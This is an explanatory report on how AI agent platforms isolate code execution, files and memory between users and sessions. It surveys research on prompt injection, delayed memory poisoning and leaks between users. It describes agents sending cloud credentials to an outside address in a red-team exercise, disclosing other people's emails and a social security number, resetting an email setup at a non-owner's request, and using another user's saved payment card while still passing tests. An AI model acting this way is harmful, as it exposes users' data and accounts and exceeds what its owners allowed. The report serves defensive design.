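AgentCore Instances runs each session on its own server from EC2, AWS's server rental service, in the operator's AWS account. AWS's *Instances* recommends it for work that needs graphics processors, lasts for days or involves several agents. Two agents share a server if the operator has given them the same server template, which AWS calls a capacity provider, and the application calls both with the same session ID. They can then work on the same files. AWS warns that agents on the same server are not isolated from each other, whether they run in containers or as ordinary processes, and that they must all trust one another.

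That warning affects how an application chooses session IDs. Suppose the data-analysis service has one agent that reads payroll files and another that installs packages on request, both using the same template. If the application reuses an employee's session ID for both agents, code from an unknown package author runs on the server that holds the payroll files. The two tasks are then no longer isolated from each other, although the employee's session is still separate from everyone else's.

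AWS starts each Lambda MicroVM from a saved image of the prepared environment, so a new one contains the application but none of an earlier user's files. Suspending a microVM while the user is away saves money and preserves both memory and disk, so a process that a script left running continues when the microVM resumes. AgentCore restores only files after a restart.

Anthropic uses different boundaries for claude.ai and Claude Cowork because they protect different things. Code in claude.ai runs on Anthropic's servers, where the boundary protects Anthropic's infrastructure and keeps its customers apart. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs on the user's own computer, so its boundary, a virtual machine, has to protect the rest of that computer. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel and can access only the folder the user selected and a settings folder. Anthropic acknowledges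 that a compromised agent could still damage files in the selected folder, and lets users mount folders as read-only or without permission to delete.

Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so when the machine failed to start, users couldn't ask the agent what was wrong. Anthropic therefore kept code execution inside the virtual machine but moved out the program that calls the model and chooses the next step. It judges the loss of security to be minimal, since the virtual machine still restricts the files and network that the agent's code can reach. The same division would suit the data-analysis service, because users could keep talking to the agent while the sandbox restarts.

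Kubernetes Agent Sandbox is an open-source project for running agents' code on clusters that operators manage themselves. It gives each sandbox a stable identity and lets the operator choose the isolation boundary with one setting. The software doesn't require one sandbox per session, but Podala Narasimha recommends using one and deleting it afterwards, because a sandbox passed from user to user could carry contamination between them. The project can also start sandboxes before they are needed, which reduces waiting without leaving users with a sandbox that someone else has used.

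### What platforms mean by "session"

Cloudflare uses "session" for something that provides no isolation between users. Its *Session management* page defines a session as a shell, the program that accepts typed commands, and compares several sessions to terminal tabs on one computer. Each session has its own working directory and environment variables, which are named settings that programs can read, but all sessions in a sandbox share the same files and processes. If the data-analysis service gave firm A one Cloudflare sandbox and each employee a session in it, the marketing script could still open the salary list.

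Cloudflare states that sessions are not a security boundary between users and recommends a separate sandbox for each user. It also suggests using sessions to keep an agent's credentials away from the application the agent builds. That can prevent accidental use of the credentials, but Cloudflare warns in its security guidance that all code in a sandbox can read any value placed there.

Microsoft Foundry distinguishes a session, which is the sandbox and its saved files, from a conversation, which is the record of messages, tool calls and responses. Other companies may use one word for both. If an application continues a chat by referring to the previous response but leaves out the session ID, the model has the earlier messages but works in a new sandbox without the uploaded files. If the application reuses only the session ID, the model has the files but not the earlier messages. An application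 that uses the conversation ID gets both, because Foundry then links the conversation to one session.

Deleting a Foundry session removes the sandbox but not the conversation, so if the agent quoted salaries in an answer, they could remain in the message history after the spreadsheet is gone. AWS makes a similar division in AgentCore, where the microVM's disk holds working files and a separate service, AgentCore Memory, can keep conversation history and user preferences after the session ends.

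AWS also uses "session" in at least one other sense. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes a policy session as a group of requests to AgentCore Gateway. The operator can apply rules across the group based on past events, such as blocking calls to outside services once an agent has read sensitive data. The policy session determines which past requests count when the gateway applies a rule, not which scripts share a disk.

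### Separate Linux users inside one sandbox

Linux user accounts take almost no resources to create, but they can separate employees who share a sandbox only if the employees' processes can't bypass file permissions. On an ordinary Linux system, each file has an owner and a set of permissions, and the kernel checks these against the account of any process that tries to open the file. The administrator account, root, can bypass this check. Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, and a process that holds the relevant ones can bypass file permissions even if it runs under another account.

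Separate user accounts for payroll and marketing would not keep their files apart in a Cloudflare sandbox, because every process there has root's capabilities and can switch to the root account. Commands will still show different owners for the files, which could lead an operator to believe the separation works.

AgentCore's session storage lets developers set file permissions and displays them correctly, but it doesn't enforce them, so every attempt to open a file succeeds. AWS explains that the agent is the only user in the microVM. This design is sensible if the application keeps to one user per session. If an operator put several employees into one session, file permissions would not keep their files in that storage separate.

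When an operator attaches a file system to AgentCore, they specify one numeric user ID, and every file operation through that connection runs under it. The file system therefore can't distinguish a payroll script from a marketing script, even if they run in different sessions.

AWS recommends running an agent's container under an account other than root, to limit what an attacker can do after exploiting a flaw in the agent's code. Separate accounts can also keep files apart on a conventional server where untrusted code cannot become root, but all the accounts still depend on the same kernel. On AgentCore Instances, AWS advises operators to put mutually untrusted workloads in different sessions. Since November 2026, an agent on some of the service's server types can also start lightweight virtual machines inside its session, so an operator can keep a long-running shared workspace and still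 run each untrusted script in its own virtual machine.

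## When the users of one tenant can share an environment

With session environments, the operator doesn't have to judge how far colleagues trust each other. But every analysis starts on an empty disk, and firm A's 50 employees, who work together, may reasonably object to that.

### What colleagues gain from sharing

Colleagues share an employer who knows who they are and can dismiss anyone who misuses a system. They also often have rights to the same data. If all ten members of a sales team can already open every file on the team's drive, running their agents in one environment doesn't let any of them read anything new.

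Sharing also saves time. If an analysis needs packages that take four minutes to install, only the first user of a shared environment has to wait. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, provides much of this benefit while running each task in its own container. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that Codex saves the container's state after setup and starts later tasks from that copy for up to 12 hours. In business accounts, everyone with access to the same configuration shares the saved copy, so colleagues share the installed packages but not the files an agent creates while working. A hostile package installed during setup would still reach everyone who uses the copy.

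Colleagues also hand work to each other. OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a language model to chat services, files and a command line. Its *Team setup* describes sessions that any member of a team can open, steer or take over, with a record of who started each one and who gave instructions. If an analyst falls ill halfway through a report, a colleague can continue with the data the agent has already cleaned.

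In *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), Anthropic draws on its staff's experience with Claude Tag, an agent that works in channels of the chat service Slack, to argue for broad shared access. Anthropic says each system the agent can use makes the others more valuable, because one answer can combine a chat thread, a document and a database query. But Claude Tag gives every Slack thread its own sandbox, and channel members share the agent's credentials, so teams can get this benefit without putting everyone's files on one disk.

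### OpenClaw's rule for teams

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, receives messages and passes them to agents. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one Gateway for a single operator or for a "mutually trusting team", but not for users who may be hostile to each other.

The rule exists because anyone who can message an agent can ask it to use any of its tools. If the agent can read the payroll folder, everyone in the chat effectively can too. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can also read and search the sessions of every other agent on the Gateway, including other users' transcripts, and can run commands on the host without asking for approval. OpenClaw chose the approval default for a single trusted operator, but it also applies to a company's team server unless someone changes the setting.

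Administrators can assign roles that limit which sessions and agents each person may use. OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* describes these roles as a way to organise people who already trust each other. For strong separation between people or teams, OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* recommends running separate Gateways under separate system accounts or on separate hosts.

Within a Gateway that uses sandboxes, a scope setting determines the isolation unit:

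| Scope | Runs that share an environment | Result for firm A's 50 users |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | All sandboxed sessions on the Gateway | One environment for everyone |
| Agent | All sandboxed sessions of one agent | One environment, or one per department if each department has its own agent |
| Session | One session | One environment for each session |

OpenClaw makes an exception for people whose role requires a sandbox, such as guests. Whatever the scope, it gives different guests separate environments but reuses each guest's environment for all of that guest's sessions. Identified guests therefore get one environment per person even when an administrator chooses the session scope.

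The scope doesn't change what an agent may do outside its sandbox. According to OpenClaw, keeping users' sessions and memory separate helps privacy but doesn't give each user separate rights on the host. For customers who don't trust each other, OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* recommends a complete Gateway for each customer, in a hardened container with its own files and credentials. It suggests gVisor, Kata Containers or microVMs for riskier work, and separate machines for hostile tenants.

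By these rules, firm A and firm B each need their own Gateway. Firm A's employees can share one if they trust each other. OpenClaw adds that a company's shared agent should do only business work, on a dedicated machine or in a dedicated container, without personal accounts. The company has to decide for itself whether 50 people in several departments trust each other enough to share a Gateway.

### Five conditions for sharing

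For an operator who has to make that decision, a shared environment is sufficient if all of these conditions hold:

1. Every user may see all the data in the environment.
2. Every user may use all the credentials that code in the environment can use.
3. Someone responsible has reviewed the code, including the packages.
4. No outside content can steer the agent.
5. The users accept that one person's mistake can damage another's work.

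A team of ten analysts could meet all five conditions. Suppose they run the same reviewed report every month, with a fixed list of packages, on sales figures that all of them can open. They keep backups, and the agent reads nothing from outside the firm. Separate environments would add little for this team.

Departments with separate duties, such as Firm A's payroll and marketing, don't have equal data rights. Data rights also differ within a company that is negotiating an acquisition. *GreyZone* (2026) tested this second case in Clawith, a system in which workplace agents have their own workspaces and message each other. A private agent held a management-only memo with the company's maximum bid, the contact on the other side and the deadline. In a group chat, an ordinary employee asked a different agent for this information. That agent got it from the private agent and posted it to the group.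 Separate workspaces didn't prevent the leak because the agents could still message each other. If they had shared a disk, the group's agent might have been able to open the memo without asking the private agent.

The operator could instead tell the model who may see what. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on tasks such as guarding a salary database while simulated colleagues asked questions, some falsely claiming to have permission. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 out of 100 in the first round of questions to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping the people who did have permission. GLM-5.3 had the best balance, with 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for helping. Newer models may do better, but 50 employees can ask an agent many questions in a year, and a single wrong answer can reveal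 the salaries. File permissions or separate environments don't become less reliable with repeated requests.

Contractors usually don't have the same credentials as employees. Suppose firm A hires a contractor for three months to draw sales charts, and the agent's execution role can also query the customer database. The contractor has no account on the database but can ask the agent to query it. Claude Tag works this way by design. A channel member without access to a code repository can have the agent read it if an administrator has given the channel access to it. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* presents this as an advantage because the agent's abilities are predictable when they never depend on who is asking.

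Anthropic suggests that administrators can match a channel's access to its least-privileged member. In the example, either the agent loses access to the customer database for everyone in the channel or the contractor has to use a different channel. In July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*, the agent was off by default in any channel that included a guest. Once someone turns the agent on in a channel shared with another company, it can use that channel's credentials on behalf of the other company's staff. Anthropic therefore tells administrators to check a channel's credentials before sharing the channel.

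OpenClaw handles contractors with a guest role. A guest's code runs in a sandbox with a private workspace and, by default, no network access. However, in the sample configuration guests can read every shared session, including tool output. If a colleague's agent printed part of the customer database in a shared session, the contractor can read it there, even though the contractor's code can't open the colleague's files. OpenClaw therefore advises teams to keep sensitive work in draft sessions.

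Agents rarely meet the condition that their code be reviewed. A team can review a script it runs every month and pin the versions of its packages, but an agent that writes a new script for every question soon produces more code than anyone will read. Asking users to approve each action is a poor substitute for review, because they can start approving out of habit. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each request the more of them they saw.

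Anyone in a group chat can write to the agent, so it is hard to keep out content that can steer it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to a chat server, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners. One gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine, none of which concerned that person. Another refused to reveal a social security number from an email, but disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email. The researchers were looking for failures and didn't measure how often they happen. The separate virtual machines didn't help in these cases, because the agents used access that their owners had given them.

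OpenClaw warns of the same danger in a company's Slack workspace, where text from one sender can affect files and devices that everyone uses. Outside content can reach the data-analysis service without a group chat, for instance in a supplier's spreadsheet.

The last condition is that the users can tolerate a mistake that affects all of them. In one case that Shapira and colleagues describe, someone other than the owner asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup, and did so once that person agreed. The owner had to reinstall the email software, and the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. In an environment shared by 50 people, a similar reset could stop everyone's work. Losing an hour may be acceptable to a team with good backups, but not to one closing the quarterly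 accounts. Backups also help little if nobody notices that a faulty script has changed a few figures.

### Trust in a colleague does not cover the agent's code

Suppose firm A's employees have equal rights and honest intentions. There is still a case against letting them share an environment for agents:

1. Firm A trusts its employees not to harm each other on purpose.
2. If an employee writes a script, or reads and understands it, this trust reasonably extends to the script, apart from mistakes.
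3. An agent's script comes from a model. It may load packages by people the employee has never heard of, and the model may have followed instructions hidden in a document.
4. The employee can't vouch for such a script, however trustworthy the employee is.
5. In a shared environment, the script can reach the work of all 50 employees. One unlucky session therefore exposes the other 49 to an outsider whom firm A never chose to trust.
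6. The operator should therefore choose the isolation unit according to what a single run of unreviewed code may reach. That is at most one user's session, and less if the job needs less.

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 illustrates the fourth step. A researcher on the company's security team sent an employee a harmful prompt that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, and the employee, meaning no harm, gave it to the company's coding agent. Anthropic reports that the agent sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The company adds that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done so too.

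The figure describes a single prompt, so it doesn't measure how often such tricks work. It does show that the model may offer no protection when a trusted user passes on an outsider's instructions. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the agent, by limiting egress and keeping the credentials out of its reach. A session environment wouldn't have protected any credentials inside it, but it would have kept the agent from reaching those of other employees.

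Models have become good at ignoring hostile instructions in documents, which makes sharing an environment less risky. In one test reported by Anthropic, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. After 100 attempts in which the attacker adapted to the model's responses, the rate was 5 to 6%. This resistance helps little when the instruction comes from the user, as in the exercise, and not at all when a package contains hostile code that runs without the model's involvement.

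Hostile content can also take effect after the session that brought it in has ended. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) studied attacks in which content stays in an agent's conversation history, memory or reusable skills until an unrelated request activates it. Models that resisted attacks within one request were still vulnerable to these delayed ones, and reusable skills were the most vulnerable of the three kinds of storage. If colleagues share such storage, content that one user brings in can later harm another.

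### How many users a bad session can reach

A rough calculation shows how much the isolation unit matters. Suppose firm A's 50 employees together start 200 sessions a day on 250 working days, or 50,000 a year. If hostile code runs in 1 session in 10,000, the firm will have 5 such sessions a year on average.

For each bad session, every user whose files it can reach counts as one exposure. If the whole tenant shares an environment, each bad session can reach the files of up to 50 users, so 5 bad sessions cause at most 5 × 50 = 250 exposures. The maximum falls to 5 × 1 = 5 if each session has its own environment.

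The 1 in 10,000 chance is an illustrative assumption. The calculation also assumes that a tenant environment holds files from all 50 users, that a session environment holds files from only one, and that the hostile code stays inside its boundary. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected bad sessions a year | Most exposures with a tenant environment | Most exposures with session environments |
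|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 250 | 5 |
| Hostile code in 1 session in 1,000 | 50 | 2,500 | 50 |
| Hostile code in 1 session in 100,000 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 500 users and 2,000 sessions a day | 50 | 25,000 | 50 |
| Execution role can fetch every user's files | 5 | 250 | 250 |

Sharing one environment across a tenant multiplies the number of exposures by the number of users in it, compared with giving each session its own environment. This ratio doesn't depend on the chance that a session runs hostile code, so an operator can compare the two designs without knowing that chance. The tenant's size matters more to the comparison. If the numbers of users and sessions both grow tenfold, exposures in a tenant environment grow a hundredfold, because there are ten times as many hostile sessions and each reaches ten times as many people. With session environments, exposures grow only tenfold.

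The last row shows that an operator can pay for session environments and gain nothing from them if the shared execution role is too broad.

A middle option is to isolate by department. If firm A had five departments of ten people, and each department had its own environment and storage rights, the 5 bad sessions would cause at most 50 exposures. Most of the reduction comes from no longer having everyone share one environment.

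If sessions go bad independently of each other, the chance of at least one bad session across the tenant in a year is about 99%. With a shared tenant environment, any bad session can expose every employee. With a separate environment for each session, an employee who starts 1,000 sessions a year has about a 10% chance of being exposed.

Bad sessions may not be independent. If someone takes over a popular package, dozens of sessions could install the hostile version on the same day. Fifty bad sessions in one day every ten years also average 5 a year. If each belonged to a different employee, all fifty employees would be exposed even if every session had its own environment. Smaller units limit the spread of hostile code between sessions, but they don't help when each session installs the code itself. Reviewing packages and restricting egress help in both cases.

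The counts also don't account for time. Hostile code that stays in a tenant environment can take every file users upload until someone removes the code, but the calculation counts each user only once per bad session, which makes the tenant environment look better than it is. Saved session storage causes a similar problem, but only for that session's user.

If a shared environment is easier to maintain, hostile code might get in less often. The chance of that happening would have to fall by a factor of 50, to 1 in 500,000, to bring the total down to 5 exposures. Careful package review might achieve this, but the operator could use the same reviewed packages in session environments and reduce exposures there too.

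### If colleagues could see the data anyway

One objection is that the calculation counts harmless events. If a marketing employee is allowed to open all the sales files, it hardly matters that the employee's script can reach them.

Colleagues often can't see all of the data, such as payroll. Where they can, the objection is right that nobody learns a colleague's secret through the shared disk. But the package author has no right to see any of the files. Hostile code in the marketing employee's session would send that employee's files to an outsider, and in a shared environment it could send everyone's.

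Permission to read a file also doesn't include permission to change it. A sales team may let all its members open the forecast but only one of them edit it. If the team's scripts all run with the same rights in one environment, any script can change the forecast, and the system's records may not show whose script did it. A script can also copy 3,000 files in seconds, while an employee copying them by hand would need hours and might attract attention.

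Everyone in a Claude Tag channel can use the same credentials, but Anthropic still advises companies that run the agent's sessions on their own machines to give each session its own container. Otherwise, Anthropic warns, one session could read or alter another session's copies of transcripts and memory.

The objection is strongest when the environment has no egress and every user may read and change everything in it. Hostile code there cannot send data out directly, and the main remaining danger is damage to files. A team that has backups and accepts that danger can reasonably keep the shared environment.

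### When one session is too large

One person's session can mix material that deserves different levels of trust. Suppose the payroll employee uploads the salary list and later, in the same session, a spreadsheet from a supplier. If the spreadsheet contains hostile instructions and the agent follows them, the salaries are already on its disk. Separating users doesn't prevent this, because only one employee is involved.

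*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how easily this can happen in office work. A user asks for a summary of recent messages about a project, and the agent reads chats, emails, attachments and notes. One manipulative message could lead the agent to include unrelated personal details or send the summary to too many people. The user may not notice, because the task looks ordinary.

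The operator can split such a session into jobs that run in separate environments. One environment opens the supplier's spreadsheet without access to the salary list and returns only a table of prices. Another holds the salary list, runs reviewed packages and has no egress. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement, in which a helper agent reads untrusted content and passes on structured facts instead of the original text. It warns that the main agent may trust these facts too much because they come from its own helper. In the example, ordinary code could check that the table contains only numbers in the expected columns before the agent sees it.

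Some jobs need both files at once, such as comparing the supplier's fees with the salaries of staff who do the same work, so the script has to run in the environment that holds the salary list. Passing the script the checked table instead of the supplier's file keeps the supplier's text away from the salaries. Blocking egress stops a hostile package in the script from sending the salaries out directly.

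A session can also have several users, as when several people in a Claude Tag thread give instructions to an agent in one sandbox. If one of them lets the agent use a personal account for a task, the agent does that task with that person's rights but handles other people's requests in the thread with the channel's rights. Anthropic designed the agent to treat what others write during the task as information, not instructions, but this depends on the model making that distinction correctly every time. If someone would rather not reach certain data through a shared channel, Anthropic recommends a direct message to the agent, which starts a session with only that user and their rights.

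## Experiments on state shared between users and runs

Several research groups have tested what happens when users or runs share state, meaning anything one piece of work leaves behind that another can find. Most of these experiments concern an agent's memory rather than its disk. A new environment for each session, such as a microVM, starts without earlier files and processes. But agent memory is usually stored in a database outside that environment, and the application keeps the record of the conversation, so both are still there when the next session starts.

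To give an agent memory, the application saves a note after a request. The note may contain the question, the answer and the code that produced it. When a new request arrives, the application finds the saved notes that most resemble it and adds them to the model's prompt. If all users share one store, a note from a payroll session can end up in the prompt for a marketing request.

### Contamination between well-meaning users

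Colleagues who share an agent's memory can unintentionally spoil each other's results. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital agent. One user asks it to count last year's patients, specifying that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent correctly answers 2 and saves the exchange. A colleague who means the calendar year then asks the same question without the explanation. The agent applies the saved definition and answers 2 again, although the right answer is now 0.

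The researchers call this unintentional cross-user contamination and tested it in two systems, both running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first, EHRAgent, answers questions about patient records by writing code that queries a database, and it stores each question with its code in memory. The researchers ran it on two collections of hospital records, MIMIC-III and eICU. The second, MURMUR, simulates a Slack workspace in which one agent serves all users and sees everyone's full conversation history.

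Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions, instructions that make sense for the person who gives them, such as rounding costs to the nearest dollar for a report. They paired each convention with up to three tasks from other users and ran every pair three times. They used only tasks the agent got right without the convention, so they could attribute a changed result to it.

The result changed in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. The table gives the share of contaminated runs, first with unfiltered memory and then with a clean-up step.

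| Kind of convention | MIMIC-III (stored code) | eICU (stored code) | Slack (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a term means | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| How to process or present data | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Which procedure to follow | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

The figures for single kinds of convention rest on small samples. The Slack simulation, for example, had only three conventions of each kind.

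In the clean-up step, GPT-4o rewrote each exchange before it entered the shared state. It kept the task and the facts, removed personal conventions, and saved nothing if it couldn't separate the conventions from the rest. This nearly solved the problem in the Slack simulation, where the users shared only text. It worked less well for EHRAgent, because the conventions had also shaped the saved code and the clean-up changed only the text around it.

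In one case, a user asked for the size of the change in a patient's breathing rate, without a plus or minus sign. The agent's code subtracted the lowest reading from the highest, when it should have compared the first with the last. The clean-up deleted the user's remark about the sign from the saved question but left the code unchanged. When a later user asked for the ordinary change, which was −1, the agent copied the old code and answered 26.

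Users would struggle to notice such errors. On eICU with unfiltered memory, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that looked like normal results. MIMIC-III has a more complicated database, so contaminated code crashed or returned empty results more often. There, 41% of the failures produced no answer, which at least lets the user know that something went wrong.

Yang and colleagues didn't test shared disks, so their results apply to a shared execution environment only by analogy. The analogy is close for EHRAgent, where code passed from one user's work to another's. If firm A's employees shared one environment, an agent could similarly find a colleague's script in a folder and reuse it. Session environments would remove that script from the disk, but a copy in the agent's memory could still bring the same code into every new sandbox.

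Separating one firm from another wouldn't help either, because contamination can occur between colleagues at the same firm. Yang and colleagues suggest labelling each saved item with its user and task, checking it again before another user's request relies on it, and writing new code from a cleaned description instead of reusing old code. They didn't test these remedies.

### Using another person's account

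Another group did test labels, on memory that holds login details. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps with 99 users whose accounts an agent can log in to and change. They distinguish three events. Exposure means that another user's login reaches the text the model reads. Misuse means that the agent acts in that user's account, and harm means that the account changes as a result. The chance of harm is the product of three factors, where the vertical bar stands for "given":

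P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(misuse | exposure) × P(harm | misuse)

The equation holds exactly in AppWorld because an agent can enter another user's account only with an exposed login, and the account data the researchers checked can change only through such access.

The researchers put 763 past logins from all users into one store and retrieved five notes for each task. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, the five notes included another user's login. This exposure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 combinations of note style, search method and number of notes. Only dividing the store by user removed it.

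Misuse was rare by comparison. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash acted in someone else's account in 0 of 60 runs when the notes described earlier tasks, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 0 of 30 runs with the second kind of note.

For a harder test, So and colleagues then replaced the user's own login for one app with another user's valid login and left the rest of the memory accurate. They ran 35 tasks with seven models and changed only how the memory presented the login. The table shows the lowest and highest counts among the seven models.

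| How the memory presented the login | Runs with misuse, out of 35 | Runs that changed the other user's account |
|---|---|---|
| As the user's own record, with no owner named | 28 to 33 | 4 to 15 |
| As the user's own record, with an owner tag at the end of the line | 0 to 28 | 0 to 14 |
| With the same tag and a warning that some sessions were for other users | 0 to 23 | 0 to 12 |
| As a note about an earlier session, with no owner named | 0 to 20 | 0 to 12 |
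| As a note about an earlier session "for" a named owner | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the note names the login's owner. Across this set of tasks and an earlier one, naming the owner cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1.

For DeepSeek and the unlabelled record, the three factors were 1, 31/35 and 10/31, which multiply to a 10/35 (about 29%) chance of harm. Naming the owner lowers the second factor, which depends on the model. Dividing the store by user sets the first factor to zero, so the chance of harm no longer depends on how the model reads a note.

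The label also has to be correct. When the notes wrongly named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek misused the login in 13 or 32 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19 or 30, depending on the format. For this reason, So and colleagues recommend taking the owner's name from an authenticated session. Instructing the agent to use only the current user's logins helped less than a correct label, reducing Sonnet's misuse from 31 runs to 25. Naming owners had a small drawback, because each model completed three to five fewer tasks when its memory held only the user's own logins.

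When the researchers added the user's own login alongside the other person's, misuse fell from 31 of 35 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and 0 for Sonnet. In a firm with a shared memory, the riskiest moment may therefore be an employee's first use of a system, when the memory holds colleagues' logins but not yet the employee's own.

Ordinary software tests can miss an agent's misuse of another person's account. In 29 runs, an agent used someone else's account and still passed AppWorld's official check. In one of them, DeepSeek used another person's saved payment card to buy the earbuds the user had asked for, and the run passed all nine tests.

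AppWorld's agents act by writing code, but they get the login from the prompt, so a session environment wouldn't have kept it from them. Session environments do keep agents from reaching a login that a colleague left in a file on a shared disk, but the experiment doesn't measure how often agents would use a login they found there.

### Three ways to divide a pooled memory

MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues, traced leaks between users to pooled retrieval, in which one search covers everybody's entries. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, summarise its experiments with synthetic users. Any one of three controls could block the leak, and each acts at a different point:

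1. The operator partitions the store, so that a user's search covers only that user's entries.
2. The search covers a common store but leaves out entries whose ownership label doesn't match the user.
3. A program checks who owns each entry that the search returns, before the model sees it.

The survey gives no leak rates for the three, but they differ in how much useful memory they leave. In a test by So and colleagues, a model filtered the retrieved notes and kept only those it attributed to the current user. The filter stopped DeepSeek's misuse but left the memory empty for 44 to 48 of 60 tasks, because most of the retrieved notes belonged to other people. If the operator partitions the store, the search can still find the user's own notes, even when other people's notes match the request more closely.

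A filter also fails if one route to the data bypasses it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes tests of a running memory service that divides a tenant's agents into groups. About 44% of searches from outside a group returned the group's entry. A second gap let an agent read another group's entry by requesting it by identifier, because the service checked only the tenant for such requests. The developers closed that gap within a day, and all 36 repeat attempts by unauthorized agents failed.

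AgentMemory, another memory system, failed a test of isolation between users in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026). According to a later bug report, a shared search function had left out one of the filters. Ordinary programming errors like this are a reason to combine a partition with a check on what the search returns.

The gap in the memory service would let firm A's marketing agents read what its payroll agents saved, even if every session had its own microVM.

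Models also make mistakes when deciding who may see what in a shared memory. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for agent systems with several users, which labels each piece of information by whether the task needs it and which users may see it. Better system design reduced inappropriate sharing in outputs, memory and messages between agents, but even leading models failed to filter information reliably.

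Users' data is often stored together by default. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) examined an agent framework that had no separate sessions, so one memory held all users' records. At the time, agent frameworks had no standard way to add this separation. An operator therefore has to choose an isolation unit for memory as well as for code. For the data-analysis service, giving each session its own sandbox and each user their own memory would let an analyst's agent remember last week's work without showing it to colleagues.

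### Separate containers on a common network

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether separate sandboxes really are separate. The experiments on memory provide little evidence about this. They studied software that runs many tests of AI agents in parallel, where each run should be independent of the others. Wu, Ying and colleagues examined 14 set-ups from 15 public code repositories and ran five small probes.

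The clearest result comes from mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent that can run its commands in Docker containers. Each run gets its own container, but by default Docker connects the containers to the same virtual network. The researchers started a small service in one container and, from another, read three freshly generated markers from it intact. The containers shared no folder, and the host had opened no port for them.

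The network probe involved no model, and the researchers supplied the address of the first container. The result shows that the path exists, but not that an agent would find or use it. This distinction matters less for hostile code, because a program can try many addresses quickly.

Two changes closed the path. When the researchers switched off the second container's network, it could no longer read the marker but could still run local commands. The other change was to give each run its own network, which is standard in Harbor, a different tool for running such tests. In Harbor, the container that started the service could read its own marker, but the other container's request timed out.

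The scoring software of SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, had a different problem. It saved the results of two attempts at one task under separate names but used the same working folder for both, and the researchers showed that one attempt could overwrite the other's files. In τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service, each run loaded a fresh copy of the shop's data, and the researchers found no similar interference between runs.

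Separate containers don't share a disk or processes, but they can still affect each other through whatever connects them. Suppose the data-analysis service puts all 100 users in separate containers on Docker's default network. If a payroll script opens a web server to display a chart, a hostile package in a marketing session might be able to read from it. Replacing the containers with microVMs on a shared network wouldn't help, because the package wouldn't need to break through a kernel to reach the server.

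The service can't switch the network off because it needs to download packages. It could give each session a separate network that can reach the package registry but not other sessions. It could also give each run its own output folder and have a program outside the sandboxes copy the finished charts to where users collect them.

### How files and memory feed each other

Information can also move from a temporary disk into lasting memory. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers plant invented private facts in files in the folder where an agent is working on an unrelated task. The files have neutral names, such as form.txt for a half-finished loan application. The researchers check whether the agent opens the file, and whether the fact turns up in the memory stored for that user or for another user.

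The same thing could happen in the data-analysis service. Suppose the payroll agent reads the salary list and the application saves a note that the sales director has the highest salary. The operator destroys the microVM at the end of the session, deleting the salary list, but the note stays in the memory store. If the whole firm shares that store, a marketing agent's search may find the note.

Agents can also use shared files in place of memory. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which Das and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful goals through their instructions and then disabled the memory function. Some agents still passed the goals to later agents through shared files. An operator who switches memory off but attaches one folder to every session therefore still lets agents pass information between sessions.

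Deleting the memory may not remove everything. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) examined five commercial agents, with 732 conversations for each, and found that complete deletion substantially reduced what they revealed, but all five still revealed something the user had deleted. Keeping a salary out of memory is therefore safer than relying on deleting it later.

### Rates in real deployments

Firm A can't predict from the contamination rates of 57% to 71% how many of its analyses would go wrong. In the experiment, EHRAgent's memory held five entries, the search returned four of them, and Yang and colleagues worded the questions so that the search would find the relevant entry. The hospital figures measure how often GPT-4o misapplied a convention when it was very likely to see it. A firm would also need to know how often a search returns a convention that doesn't fit the request, which depends on what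 its employees ask and how many notes they have saved.

The number of wrong results depends heavily on how often an unsuitable convention appears, which is unknown. Suppose firm A again runs 50,000 sessions a year, and an unsuitable convention spoils the result in 60% of the sessions where one appears. The firm gets about 300 wrong results a year if one appears in 1 session in 100, but only about 3 if one appears in 1 session in 10,000.

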